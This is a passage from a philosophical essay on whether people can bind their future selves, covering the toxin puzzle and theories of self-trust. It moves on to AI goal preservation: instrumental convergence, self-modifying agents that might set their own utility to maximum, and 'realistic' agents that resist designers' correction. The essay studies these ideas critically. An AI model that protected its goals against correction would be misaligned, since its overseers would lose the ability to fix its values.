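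The nobleman's wife could provide a safeguard of this kind, because she can listen to her husband's reasons. Suppose he tells her that a new decree will let the state seize any land given to peasants. The young man would presumably have wanted her to consent, although a strict reading of her promise forbids it. If he tells her instead that he wants their sons to live like gentlemen, he is asking for what the young man warned her about. But he may say that twenty years of managing the estate have convinced him that the peasants will be worse off if they own it. She then has to judge whether he has learned this from experience or is rationalizing a wish to stay rich.

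## A resolution meant to survive a change of mind

Unlike the nobleman, who had a legal document and a loyal wife, most people who want to hold themselves to something simply decide to do it. Suppose Ines has a job interview tomorrow, and at breakfast she resolves not to drink at a party this evening. She expects that by nine o'clock, with friends around her and a bottle on the table, she will think two or three glasses can't do any harm. She doesn't ask the host to refuse her wine or arrange anything else that would stop her.

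Hinchman (2017) explains why it is puzzling that this can ever work. Forming an intention makes it rational for a person to follow through later, even if reconsidering would lead her to drop the intention. But what is rational for Ines at nine should depend on how things look to her then, and by then the wine will look harmless.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two simple responses. If Ines's ranking at nine settles what she should do at nine, she will drink, and her resolution makes no difference. If her ranking at breakfast settles it, she is more like a machine locked into a plan than someone making choices at the party.

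### Choosing resolutely

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice is closer to the view that a decision made at breakfast settles what to do later. Standard decision theory tells a person to choose whatever is best at the moment of choosing. Greene (2013) explains in *Rationality and Success* that McClennen rejects this because people who follow it can end up worse off by their own standards. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and then makes her later choices fit it.

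In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper illustrates McClennen's answer to why a later self should keep an earlier resolution. Her example is Irene, who wants to diet but expects to give up, so she is inclined to have her dentist wire her jaw shut. The figures show how much Irene values each outcome when she plans and when she is hungry.

| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
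|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when she is hungry | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Irene will go to the dentist if she can't rely on a resolution, which leaves her hungry self with a payoff of 1. Both selves do better if she can rely on one, since her planning self then gets 5 and her hungry self gets 3. The hungry Irene can see that the dentist would have been worse for her, and Piper suggests that gratitude and relief may keep her to the diet.

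By dinner time, however, nobody has wired Irene's jaw, and the dentist is no longer a threat this evening. Irene can now get 5 by eating or 3 by abstaining. She has already received the benefit of being someone who keeps her resolutions, and McClennen's theory works only if she counts that benefit as a reason to keep this one.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) isolates this problem. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. Once you have the money, you may change your mind and not drink the toxin.

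You would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. But by the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink it, and someone who expects to change her mind as soon as she is paid doesn't intend to drink. The contract also rules out hypnosis, deliberate forgetting and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" until midnight wouldn't give you the intention either.

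Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe. The million dollars gives you a reason to *intend* to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to *drink* it.

Greene's theory seems to offer a solution. He thinks a person should follow the plan that was best at the beginning, even if another act would be better now. At the beginning, the best plan is to intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, since a million dollars and a day's illness is better than nothing. Someone who reasoned like this could form the intention, and would then drink the toxin even though she already had the money. David Gauthier, whose theory of rational choice Kavka was attacking, also defended an answer to the puzzle, but most philosophers have accepted Kavka's verdict. Greene can reply that his chooser ends up rich, but she still can't name anything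 that drinking the toxin will achieve when the time comes to drink it.

### Regret when the plan is over

Ines's resolution not to drink at the party seems quite different, although she too expects to want to abandon it. Michael Bratman explains the difference by looking past the moment of action. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman proposes a no-regret condition. To form a stable intention, a person must expect that

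1. if she follows through, she won't regret it, and
2. if she doesn't follow through, she will regret it.

Ines meets both conditions, because tomorrow morning she will be glad if she stayed sober and sorry if she didn't. Her preference for wine will last only a few hours. The toxin drinker meets neither, because she expects to be sorry if she drinks the toxin and glad if she doesn't.

On this account, Ines sets aside what she will think at nine partly because of what she will think the next day, so she is not ignoring all her later judgments. In this respect she is like the person who expects to be glad she worked on her paper instead of going to a film.

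Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, offers a counterexample. Suppose the billionaire makes you the same offer, but you have an important lecture to give tomorrow afternoon. You have just thought of a serious objection to your argument, and you need all your attention for it. Reconsidering whether to drink would distract you, and that would be worse for you than a day's illness. You won't feel the toxin's effects until after the lecture.

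You now expect not to regret following through, since doing so will have left your mind free for the lecture. You also expect to regret not following through, because you would have had to reconsider first. Both of Bratman's conditions hold, but Hinchman thinks you still can't form the intention. He thinks the same even if a second billionaire offers another million for keeping the intention until noon without reconsidering it. You would then have a reason to keep the intention and a reason not to reconsider it, but still no reason to drink.

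Hinchman had earlier taken the opposite view of this case, so the verdict isn't obvious. Bratman could perhaps also insist that the regret must be about the failure to drink, not the time lost in reconsidering. But the example illustrates how it can be reasonable not to reconsider a decision even when it isn't reasonable to carry it out.

### Inviting a later self to trust

Hinchman's alternative starts from the experience of following through. If Ines refuses a glass at nine without reconsidering her decision from breakfast, she relies on her earlier self. Hinchman therefore describes forming an intention as inviting one's later self to trust one's judgment. The regret that matters is regret at having accepted the invitation, which he calls trust regret. A person who feels it can't understand how she could have let her earlier self guide her.

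At the party, Ines may distrust the judgment she made at breakfast because it now seems too strict. But she expects this distrust to fade by morning, and she won't then regret having trusted that judgment. The toxin drinker doesn't expect her distrust to fade. Her earlier judgment will look just as unreliable after she has drunk the toxin as before, and with better reason.

On Hinchman's account in *Trust and Will*, a person can trust herself without evidence that she is reliable, but she must be ready to notice evidence that she isn't. He contrasts this trust with checking her own record before acting on a decision, as she might check a stranger's. He grants that such checks make sense when she is learning a skill or when the stakes are high. If she needed them all the time, she would be managing herself as if she were someone else.

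He also describes three voters who arrive at the polls intending to vote for candidate X. Ally overhears a conversation that reminds her how X's policies will hurt her personally. She still thinks she should vote for X, but she votes for Y and regrets it almost at once. Amy overhears considerations new to her, confirms them on her phone and concludes that she should vote for Y. Annie hears a woman describe her long struggle to give up the political loyalties she grew up with. Annie, who was raised with the same loyalties, can't find a mistake in her own reasoning, but she begins to doubt that she has thought enough about how to vote.

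Hinchman says that Ally betrays her trust in herself. Amy doesn't, because you don't betray yourself by dropping an intention once you see that you ought to. Annie risks betraying herself by *keeping* her intention. Ines's resolution should likewise prevent an evening like Ally's but allow one like Amy's. If she learns at nine that the company has cancelled the interview, she can have a drink.

### Guiding without forcing

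Hinchman doesn't say exactly what makes an earlier self worth trusting, but Ferrero (2010) tries to in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*. Ferrero thinks a decision assigns the thinking to whichever self can do it best. It gives the later self what Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to disregard other reasons. Zagzebski describes beliefs accepted on authority as having much the same structure.

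Ferrero thinks that a past decision has this authority only if it meets four conditions.

1. The person was not irrational or weak-willed when she made it.
2. She is not in a better position to think about the matter now than she was then.
3. She made it from the outlook she has now, including her present cares, values and preferences.
4. She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion now if she could think as well as she did then.

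At the party, Ines can't think as clearly as she could at breakfast, but she still cares about the job. She can treat her morning's decision as a record of what she would conclude now if the room were quieter and nobody were offering her a drink. The decision saves her from reconsidering the case against drinking when she would do it badly, but it doesn't add anything to that case.

Ferrero contrasts this with what he calls strategic accounts, including McClennen's. On these accounts, people keep to their decisions because they have an extra incentive to do so, such as a wish to preserve a reputation for steadfastness. He objects that the incentive remains even if the person now has good reason to change her plan. If Ines stays sober only to protect her reputation, she still has that reason to stay sober after she learns that the interview is cancelled. On Ferrero's account, she can simply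 set the decision aside. He admits that people sometimes accept their old decisions too uncritically, and says that they should stay alert at least to the most obvious reasons for doubt.

His conditions also explain the toxin puzzle. A midnight decision to drink couldn't replace a sound afternoon judgment that drinking was worthwhile, because nobody ever made that judgment.

### Resolving to keep one's values

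Suppose Ines, at twenty-five, resolves to leave half of what she owns to strangers when she makes her will at fifty. She can't carry this out until then, so whether she does will depend on how she regards the resolution at fifty.

If the older Ines still has the same values but is tired, or her brother is pressing her to keep the money in the family, the resolution can work as it did at the party. But if she has come to care far more about her own children, it fails Ferrero's third condition, under which a person should set an old decision aside if she knows that her outlook has changed substantially. A bare resolution therefore can't protect Ines's present values if she stops sharing them, which is the change the nobleman feared.

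The older Ines might still conclude that comfort has dulled her judgment, much as the party did. She could then give her younger self's decision some authority despite now disagreeing with it. A realist about value can explain this, because the younger Ines may have seen more clearly what people owe to strangers. On the agent-relative view, it is harder to distinguish dulled judgment from a new outlook, and if her outlook is new, the old decision no longer reflects her values. On either view, she has to decide whether her judgment has dulled or her outlook has changed.

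Whether Ines can sincerely make this resolution while expecting to reject it later depends partly on why she expects to reject it. She is in a better position than the toxin drinker in one way, because the toxin drinker already sees that there will be no reason to drink, whereas Ines believes strangers will still need the money when she is fifty, whether or not she then cares. Hinchman doesn't require a person to believe she will follow through. She need only think that if she doesn't, she will have been wrong to refuse her earlier self's invitation. Ines can think this if she expects comfort to corrupt her. But if she expects a brute change of values and holds the agent-relative view, she should expect her older self to have no reason to comply, so it is doubtful that she can form the intention at all.

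Later changes of values also pose a problem for Bratman's condition. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She loves them now and plans to spend a week showing it, although she knows that once the cult has changed her she will always regret having done so. This regret obviously shouldn't stop her. But Hinchman doesn't think we can always ignore regrets that would come from a change of outlook. He says it can be appropriate to anticipate ordinary changes, such as growing more conservative or losing one's contempt for the suburbs after having children, and irrational not to. Even so, a person may foresee such a change without letting it decide which regrets count. On his view, she should ask whether she would regret her plan from a later point of view that continues the thinking behind it, which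 may not be the one she will actually have.

By this test, Ines can probably form a firm intention to send her aunt's money to the malaria charity next month, even if she expects to regret it at fifty. The test gives less support to her resolution about the will, because the older Ines would have to act after her values had changed, while the woman in the cult example acts before hers do. Under the test, which of Ines's later regrets count also depends largely on her present outlook. But her expected drift to the right is one of the ordinary changes that Hinchman mentions, so she can't dismiss a later regret just because it would come from a change in her values.

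### Trusting a later self or counting on it

So far, the self who acts has trusted the self who decided. Hinchman thinks the self who decides also trusts the self who will act. When Ines makes up her mind at breakfast, she trusts her later self at the party to reconsider only if that becomes reasonable.

Perhaps she only needs to expect that woman to cooperate. Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves, and says such a promise could help one of them intend to drink the toxin. She could predict that her pride would make her drink, without any view about whether she would be judging well at the time. Ines could likewise count on her stubbornness to keep her sober.

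In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White defends some planning of this kind. If you know that you would say something cruel to your mother on the phone, it may be right not to ring her. But he objects to a friend who comes into money and merely predicts that he will gamble it away, as if the choice weren't his. White also objects to taking advantage of one's own expected failings. Ines would do this if she spent her aunt's money on a kitchen now, on the grounds that she will be too selfish to give it away later.

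Expected cooperation can therefore be enough to get a resolution carried out. But stubbornness would also keep Ines sober after the company had cancelled the interview, and it would make the nobleman hand over his land even after a decree had let the state seize it from the peasants. If Ines wants to abandon her resolution for good reasons but not for excuses, she has to let her later self tell them apart, which gives that self's judgment some authority.

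At the party, this authority can be slight. Ines can trust herself to recognise that an interview has been cancelled and still give no weight to what she will think about a third glass. The authority is harder to limit with the will, because the older Ines would have to decide whether twenty-five years of family life had taught her something about what parents owe their children or only given her an excuse. She would have to decide this with the very judgment her younger self distrusts. The younger Ines can refuse to rely on that judgment, but then she needs pride or a lawyer to hold her to her plan, and she will probably remain bound to it even if she turns out to have been wrong.

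## An agent that protects its goals from change

Ines has to rely on pride or a lawyer because she can't stop her values from changing. An agent that could prevent such changes would have a simpler way to get what it wants now. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and faces an alteration that would make it enjoy burning them. The altered agent would be quite content, but it would destroy the books it had collected. Because the agent loves books now, it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration.

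The argument applies to goals in general, not just to books. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* by saying that a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the agent pursue it too. Omohundro concluded that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals. By "drive" he means only a tendency, but *Instrumental succession* notes that some readers have objected to the word because it suggests human desire. Bostrom (2012) makes a similar complaint in *The Superintelligent Will*. He says that filling in a tax return helps people get most of what they want, but we wouldn't normally say that they have a drive to do it.

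Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, where a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. He combines this orthogonality thesis with an instrumental convergence thesis, that some things are useful for so many final goals that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. He includes goal preservation among these, along with survival, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

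His argument covers only final goals. An intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns more, just as Ines would switch charities if she found one that saved more lives. Bostrom thinks that for software, preserving goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself has no reason to keep any particular copy running, so long as something continues to pursue its goal.

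### Paperclips and staples

Suppose a machine cares only about making paperclips. It expects to make 100 if it keeps this goal, but only 5 if it comes to value staples instead, perhaps from wire already in the press. Judged by its present goal, keeping that goal is better by 95 paperclips. It should therefore be willing to give up to 95 paperclips to prevent a change that would otherwise be certain, or up to 9.5 to prevent one that has a 10% chance of happening.

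After the change, the machine might make a thousand staples and count that as a great success. But it gives staples no value now, when it is deciding whether to change, so the thousand staples don't enter its calculation. Once it valued staples, it would reason the same way and protect its new goal just as firmly.

Bostrom allows four exceptions. The first is social signalling. Suppose a supplier would provide enough wire for 40 extra paperclips, but only to a machine that values keeping its word for its own sake. If honouring the agreement would mean making 10 fewer paperclips, the machine should adopt this new final goal, because it would still expect to gain 30. Second, other agents may care what goals the machine has, and it may change them to please or frustrate those agents. Third, it may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that is motivated by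 compassion. Fourth, part of its goal may take up too much memory. If a rule for valuing gold paperclips uses memory worth 2 paperclips and has a one in a thousand chance of ever making a difference of 500 paperclips, the rule is worth only 0.5 and the machine should delete it.

In all four cases, the machine changes a final goal because doing so serves its present final goals. The exceptions therefore limit goal preservation, but the later goal plays no part in justifying the change.

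People seem much more relaxed about this. Bostrom observes that we often let our values drift, perhaps because we don't know exactly what they are. He also discusses people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake although they don't particularly like children now. Some may already want to become someone who cares about another person that way. Others may want certain experiences and the role of a parent, and the change in values comes with that role. Both explanations again depend on what the person already wants. They don't fit Ines's expected drift on inheritance, because nothing she values now gives her a reason to want it.

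### Judging the future by one's present goal

The paperclip calculation assumes that the machine judges the future by the goal it has now. Everitt and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function scores each state of affairs between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores over time, multiplying by another factor of γ for each step into the future. Because γ is less than 1, later scores count for less.

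Let u₁ be the agent's present utility function, u₂ the one it will have after its first choice, and so on. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be what has happened by the end of each step. A *hedonistic* agent tries to maximise the expected value of

u₂(x₁) + γu₃(x₂) + γ²u₄(x₃) + …

It scores each later moment by the utility function it will have then. The other two kinds of agent use the present function throughout:

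u₁(x₁) + γu₁(x₂) + γ²u₁(x₃) + …

An *ignorant* agent predicts outcomes as if it would keep following its present policy, its rule for choosing actions, even after modifying itself. A *realistic* agent takes into account that a modified version of itself would choose differently.

| | Scores later moments by | Attitude to changing its goal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | seeks a change | comes to care only about surviving |
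| Ignorant | its present utility function | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

The hedonistic agent can get the highest possible total by adopting a utility function that gives every state of affairs a score of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A hedonistic paperclip machine would therefore drop both paperclips and staples for a goal that anything satisfies. The ignorant machine expects 100 paperclips whether or not it changes its goal, so it may change the goal for no reason and end up making 5. The realistic machine keeps its goal because it expects 100 paperclips if it does and only 5 if it doesn't.

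Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug, it can type a command that permanently sets its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would type the command and might then worry only about someone changing it back. A realistic agent would keep looking for good moves, because it would see that its altered self would have no reason to play well.

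They prove that if a realistic agent chooses its first policy optimally, any policy it later gives itself will also act optimally by its original utility function in every situation it actually reaches. The agent can still rewrite itself to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified, while this result covers all optimal policies.

But the theorem doesn't show why an agent should be realistic. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that such agents do well by their original utility function, since that is what they maximise. They assume that the original function captures what the designers want, which gives the designers a good reason to build a realistic agent. Ines has no designer, and her original question was whether she should judge the future by her present values.

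The hedonistic agent shows that complete deference to one's later values can go badly wrong. It judges each later moment by the goals it will have then, and because it can choose those goals, it chooses ones that are trivially easy to satisfy. Pettigrew's method faced a milder form of this problem when Aneri could make peace with oppression. But Ines can't choose what she will value at fifty, and the values she expects to have aren't especially easy to satisfy, so the example gives her no reason to ignore them altogether.

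The realistic agent has faults of its own. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to refine its goals as it learns, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its short-run expected utility, given its current beliefs.

### How often keeping a goal is the best choice

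Having a reason to protect a goal doesn't mean that protecting it is the best thing to do. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he probably won't try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. We also have to consider what an agent would give up by protecting its goal and what else it could do.

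Sometimes an agent can best achieve its goal by letting that goal change. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with two buttons in front of her. She wants only to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing it will make her want only to press the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right one will restore her original desire. If she has ten turns and alternates between the buttons, starting with the left, she gets five left presses. If she protects her present desire by never pressing the left button, she gets none. This couldn't happen in Everitt and colleagues' model, because the agent there can combine any action with any utility function, whereas Sia can't press the left button without changing what she wants.

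To find out whether such cases are typical, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about Sia's desires and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He assumes that

1. before we learn anything about her, we expect her to find every possible way the world might turn out equally desirable,
2. each outcome is as likely to be better than this expected level by a given amount as to be worse by the same amount, and
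3. learning how much she desires some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she desires the others.

He also assumes that she maximises expected utility. In a single choice between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either. But a choice about her desires affects her later choices, which changes these probabilities.

Suppose an agent can keep her desires or change them, and that afterwards she will choose between *a* and *b*. If she changes them, she will certainly choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, she never has a reason to change her desires. If she prefers *b*, she should keep them so that she will choose *b*. If she prefers *a*, she will choose it either way, so changing them makes no difference.

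Gallow also considers the case where she cares about her desires as well as what she gets. If she changes her desires, she gets one outcome, *a* with her new desires. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two outcomes, *a* or *b* with her old desires. The better of two random outcomes is more likely than not to be better than a third, so she has a more than 50% chance of keeping her desires. If all three outcomes have the same probability distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, and the chance is 2/3. With ten options to choose from later, the chance would be 10/11.

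In the remaining third of cases, Sia changes her desires because she happens to like the combination of *a* and the new desires. This depends on Gallow's assumption that how much she likes *a* with the new desires is independent of how much she likes *a* with the old ones. A machine that cares only about the number of paperclips doesn't fit that assumption, since it values a hundred paperclips equally whatever it will want when it has them. Such a machine is closer to the first case, in which Sia never has a reason to change. For ordinary goals, then, the bias towards keeping them may be stronger than the 2/3 figure suggests.

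Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but he concludes that the biases he found "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. He expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but he has no way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. He also grants the random draw only for the sake of argument, since an AI system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. And an agent may be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

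Gallow's result helps an observer who doesn't know what an agent wants. Ines knows what she wants, so she can work out directly how much less fully her present goals would be achieved if she no longer held them.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so makes them better at achieving those goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to achieve an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. If Ines wants to prevent deaths from malaria but gives money to a charity she knows does nothing, she fails in means-rationality. When she asks whether strangers deserve as much of her concern as her own children, she is thinking about ends.

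The instrumental convergence thesis concerns means-rationality. Its supporters usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, so they can't assume that a superintelligence will have good reasons for its final goals. Assuming ends-rationality wouldn't clearly support their case anyway, because an agent that looked for reasons to have its goal might find better reasons to have a different one.

This removes some natural explanations of why anyone should protect a goal. If somebody offered Ines a pill that would make her enjoy killing, she would refuse it partly because she thinks killing is wrong, which is a reason about ends. She might also refuse because she would be miserable as a killer, but that is a reason about her well-being, and a machine might not have any. Southan and colleagues ask whether means-rationality would require her to refuse if she had neither reason.

 

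In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints until evening, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. The argument that she has done nothing irrational is as follows.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
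2. On the first day, Marian has the goal, and she spends the day painting.
3. On the second day, she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

MacIntosh would disagree, since he thinks a person can rationally replace a value only if doing so doesn't make the valued outcome less likely. Southan and colleagues can accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that the agent must keep it.

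Part of their case fits a common view of what instrumental rationality demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the "wide-scope" view, he ought to intend the killing, give up the belief, or give up the intention to stay in power, so it doesn't follow that he ought to intend the killing. Dropping an end is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, and in his case it is obviously the best.

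### When the agent makes the choice

But Marian doesn't drop her goal on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows there won't be one unless she presses it. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to something she wants at that moment, and she chooses not to keep it. If this is irrational, it is irrational on the first day, when she makes the choice.

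Southan and colleagues consider this reply and agree that means-rationality normally forbids a person from giving up means she will need later. If Marian threw away her brushes on the first evening and still wanted to paint in the morning, she would have been irrational. But they make an exception when the means given up is the goal itself, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal when it fails to achieve it.

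This answer puts the fault in the wrong place, because someone can be instrumentally irrational and still succeed, or be rational and fail. Marian is careless if she leaves her paint out in the rain, even if a neighbour happens to replace it and she gets her blue wall. If she does everything right and the wall collapses, she is merely unlucky. Her rationality depends on whether she took the means she believed necessary, and we can judge that on the day she had to take them.

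The reason for the exception also applies too widely. Suppose Ines wants her savings to go to the malaria charity when she dies, but never gets round to signing a will. When the money goes elsewhere, she will no longer have any goals, so she will never fail at a goal she still has. Yet she seems to be plainly failing to take the means to something she wants. The young nobleman also signed his document for the sake of ideals that he expected to lose. Southan and colleagues would need a different reason to limit their exception to keeping a goal and treat a will as an ordinary means, because the reason they give applies equally to the will.

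The reply is especially hard to resist for an agent that maximises expected utility. When the paperclip machine decides whether to keep its goal, the figures 100 and 5 both come from its current ranking, so choosing the 5 would break its own rule of choice at the moment it decides. An agent of this kind will change its utility function only when its present function ranks the change at least as high as the alternatives. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the usual, stronger argument that an entity purely fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it foresees would alter the function, but Sia's buttons show that it may sometimes do so.

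### Goals that depend on still having them

The timing argument works better for some goals than for others. In another of Southan and colleagues' examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Few people would say she made a mistake on Monday.

This is probably because most of us want cake only on condition that we will still feel like eating it. Similarly, Ines might want to hear a lot of jazz at fifty only on condition that she still likes it then. Losing the taste wouldn't frustrate her present wish, because the wish applies only to futures in which she still likes jazz. She has no instrumental reason to protect such a wish, though she might have another reason, such as the pleasure jazz would give her.

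Her concern about malaria is different. She wants fewer people to die of it whether or not she still cares when she is fifty. If she stops caring and gives nothing, her present goal will be less fully achieved, even though she will no longer mind. Such a goal gives her a reason to preserve it, because it applies even to futures in which she has lost it.

The distinction is independent of the one between hedonistic and realistic agents. A hedonistic agent counts its later satisfaction as a success, so it has a reason to acquire goals that are easy to satisfy. An agent with a conditional goal doesn't count losing that goal as a defeat, but it needn't gain anything by replacing it.

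The timing argument doesn't refute Bostrom's, but it shows that his argument assumes agents want their goals achieved even if they later stop caring about them. The orthogonality thesis seems to allow an intelligent agent whose final goals are all conditional on its still having them, and such an agent would have no general instrumental reason to keep them. How widely agents converge on goal preservation therefore depends on how many have goals without that condition. People who build useful machines will probably want some with such goals, since a machine that could drop its task without loss by its own standards might not finish a long one.

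Marian might also give up her goal at noon, without waiting for the night. She puts down her brush and no longer cares what colour the wall is, so she never wants a blue wall while refusing the means to it. Whether she has gone wrong depends on why she stopped caring. If she would rather spend the afternoon reading, she has weighed one goal against another. If she has realised that the colour of the wall was never worth two days' work, she has responded to a reason about ends. If the wish just vanished, this was a brute value change, and she made no choice that could be assessed for means-rationality. She seems to fail in means-rationality only if she deliberately decides to give up the goal while she still holds it, and giving it up serves nothing else she cares about.

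### Permitted, useful or required

Ines could draw three conclusions from these arguments about her own values. The weakest is that she is permitted to keep them. Southan and colleagues can accept this, since they object only to the claim that she is rationally required to. She may then keep her present view about strangers and her own children, or give it up and defer to her later one. To decide, she has to ask whether the later view is likely to be better and what she owes her future self, who will hold it.

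Keeping her present values also usually serves those values. This gives her a reason not to adopt her later values early and to resist losing her present ones. But other reasons can outweigh it, and she may have easier ways to get what she wants. Suppose she can give 100 units of money to the malaria charity over her lifetime. She expects to give all of it if she keeps her present values, and 5 if she loses them. If she gives 60 now, a later change of values can reduce her total giving by at most 40 units, rather than 95. Precommitment can in this way take the place of goal preservation, and once she has given the money, she has less reason to resist changes to her values.

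She can also keep her final values while deferring to her older self about which charities save the most lives, just as Bostrom's agent revises its subgoals.

A requirement that Ines keep her values would be much stronger. If it held without exception, any choice to let a later value replace a present one would be irrational. The reply to the timing argument supports only a narrower requirement. It would be irrational for Ines to let a value go if the value applies whether or not she still has it, she foresees losing it, she could easily prevent the loss, and nothing else she cares about favours letting it go. The last condition can easily fail, because she may also care about being fair to her older self or about not being closed-minded, and these are present values too.

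Even where the narrower requirement applies, it concerns only whether Ines's choices fit her values, not whether those values are good. At fifteen, it would have protected the view of loyalty she held then. And if she drifts as she expects, putting her own children first by fifty, she will be able to make the same calculation using her new values and conclude that she should resist any attempt to change her back.

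## An agent whose values are not yet fully worked out

Ines can protect a value from change only if she can tell when it has changed. At twenty-five, she thinks it is a moral mistake to put one's own children far ahead of strangers, but she has never decided how far is too far. She would buy her own child's lunch before a stranger's. Suppose that at fifty she pays for her daughter's piano lessons with money that could have bought several hundred mosquito nets. Even someone who knew everything Ines thought at twenty-five might not be able to tell whether she had given up her value or worked out what it required.

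A machine's goal can be vague in the same way. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that are 20 nanometres long or so flimsy that they would snap when used. The most important question is whether a clip counts if nobody could ever use it, because the machine has turned all the people and paper into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but not all of them. Nor could they just show the machine a sample and ask for more things like it, because the sample wouldn't determine which similarities matter.

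The argument for goal preservation relied on a comparison of 100 paperclips with 5. If the machine could make 1,000 staples instead, it would need to know what they were worth by its present goal, but a vague goal may not settle that. Deciding to count staples could then be either a change of goal or a clarification of the old one, and the machine couldn't tell whether it should resist it.

### Learning a final goal

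If nobody can write out a complete goal in advance, the machine must learn the rest. Petersen thinks an argument he calls Hume's dilemma makes such learning look impossible.

1. When the machine adjusts its final goal, either it has a reason or it doesn't.
2. If it has a reason, it is measuring the goal against some further standard, and meeting that standard was its real final goal all along.
3. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and an arbitrary change isn't learning.
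4. So nothing can learn a final goal.

People seem to change their values for the better. When Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than money, we think that his values have changed and that he is better for it. We could say instead that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. But as Aristotle noted, we learn very little from calling happiness the chief good until we work out what happiness is. Petersen concludes that there is no sharp line between finding the means to a vague end and deciding what the end is.

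Petersen therefore turns to specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more definite. A person does this by looking for coherence among her goals, beliefs and plans, all of which are open to revision. The machine, for example, has to revise a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres, or a goal of making clips from a material that it believes doesn't exist. On Petersen's view, coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to be a goal itself, so the dilemma doesn't apply.

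Coherence rules out some ways of filling in a goal but leaves many others. A machine could have consistent beliefs and plans under the rule that only useful clips count, or under the rule that anything of the right shape counts. Ines could consistently decide that piano lessons are too far, or that they aren't. She may not have to decide. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that ambivalence, by which they mean unresolved inconsistent desire, is sometimes appropriate.

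Learning is easier to explain if the machine has a fixed standard to learn about. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, discusses Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in an envelope. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.2 that the description counts staples as paperclips. It should then value 1,000 staples as much as 200 paperclips, and so prefer them to 100 paperclips. If it learns something about the writer that lowers this credence to 0.05, the staples are worth only 50 paperclips, and it should go back to making paperclips. It has changed its beliefs about its goal without changing the goal. Such a machine has a reason to keep its goal and to defer to its later judgment of what the goal requires, since by then it will know more about the writer.

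A realist could think of Ines in this way, with the envelope containing the facts about what parents owe strangers. On the agent-relative view, there is an envelope only if something about the present Ines, such as how she would react to particular cases, already determines what she means by "far ahead". If nothing does, her later self will have to decide what she meant rather than discover it.

### Hortense and her Tuesdays

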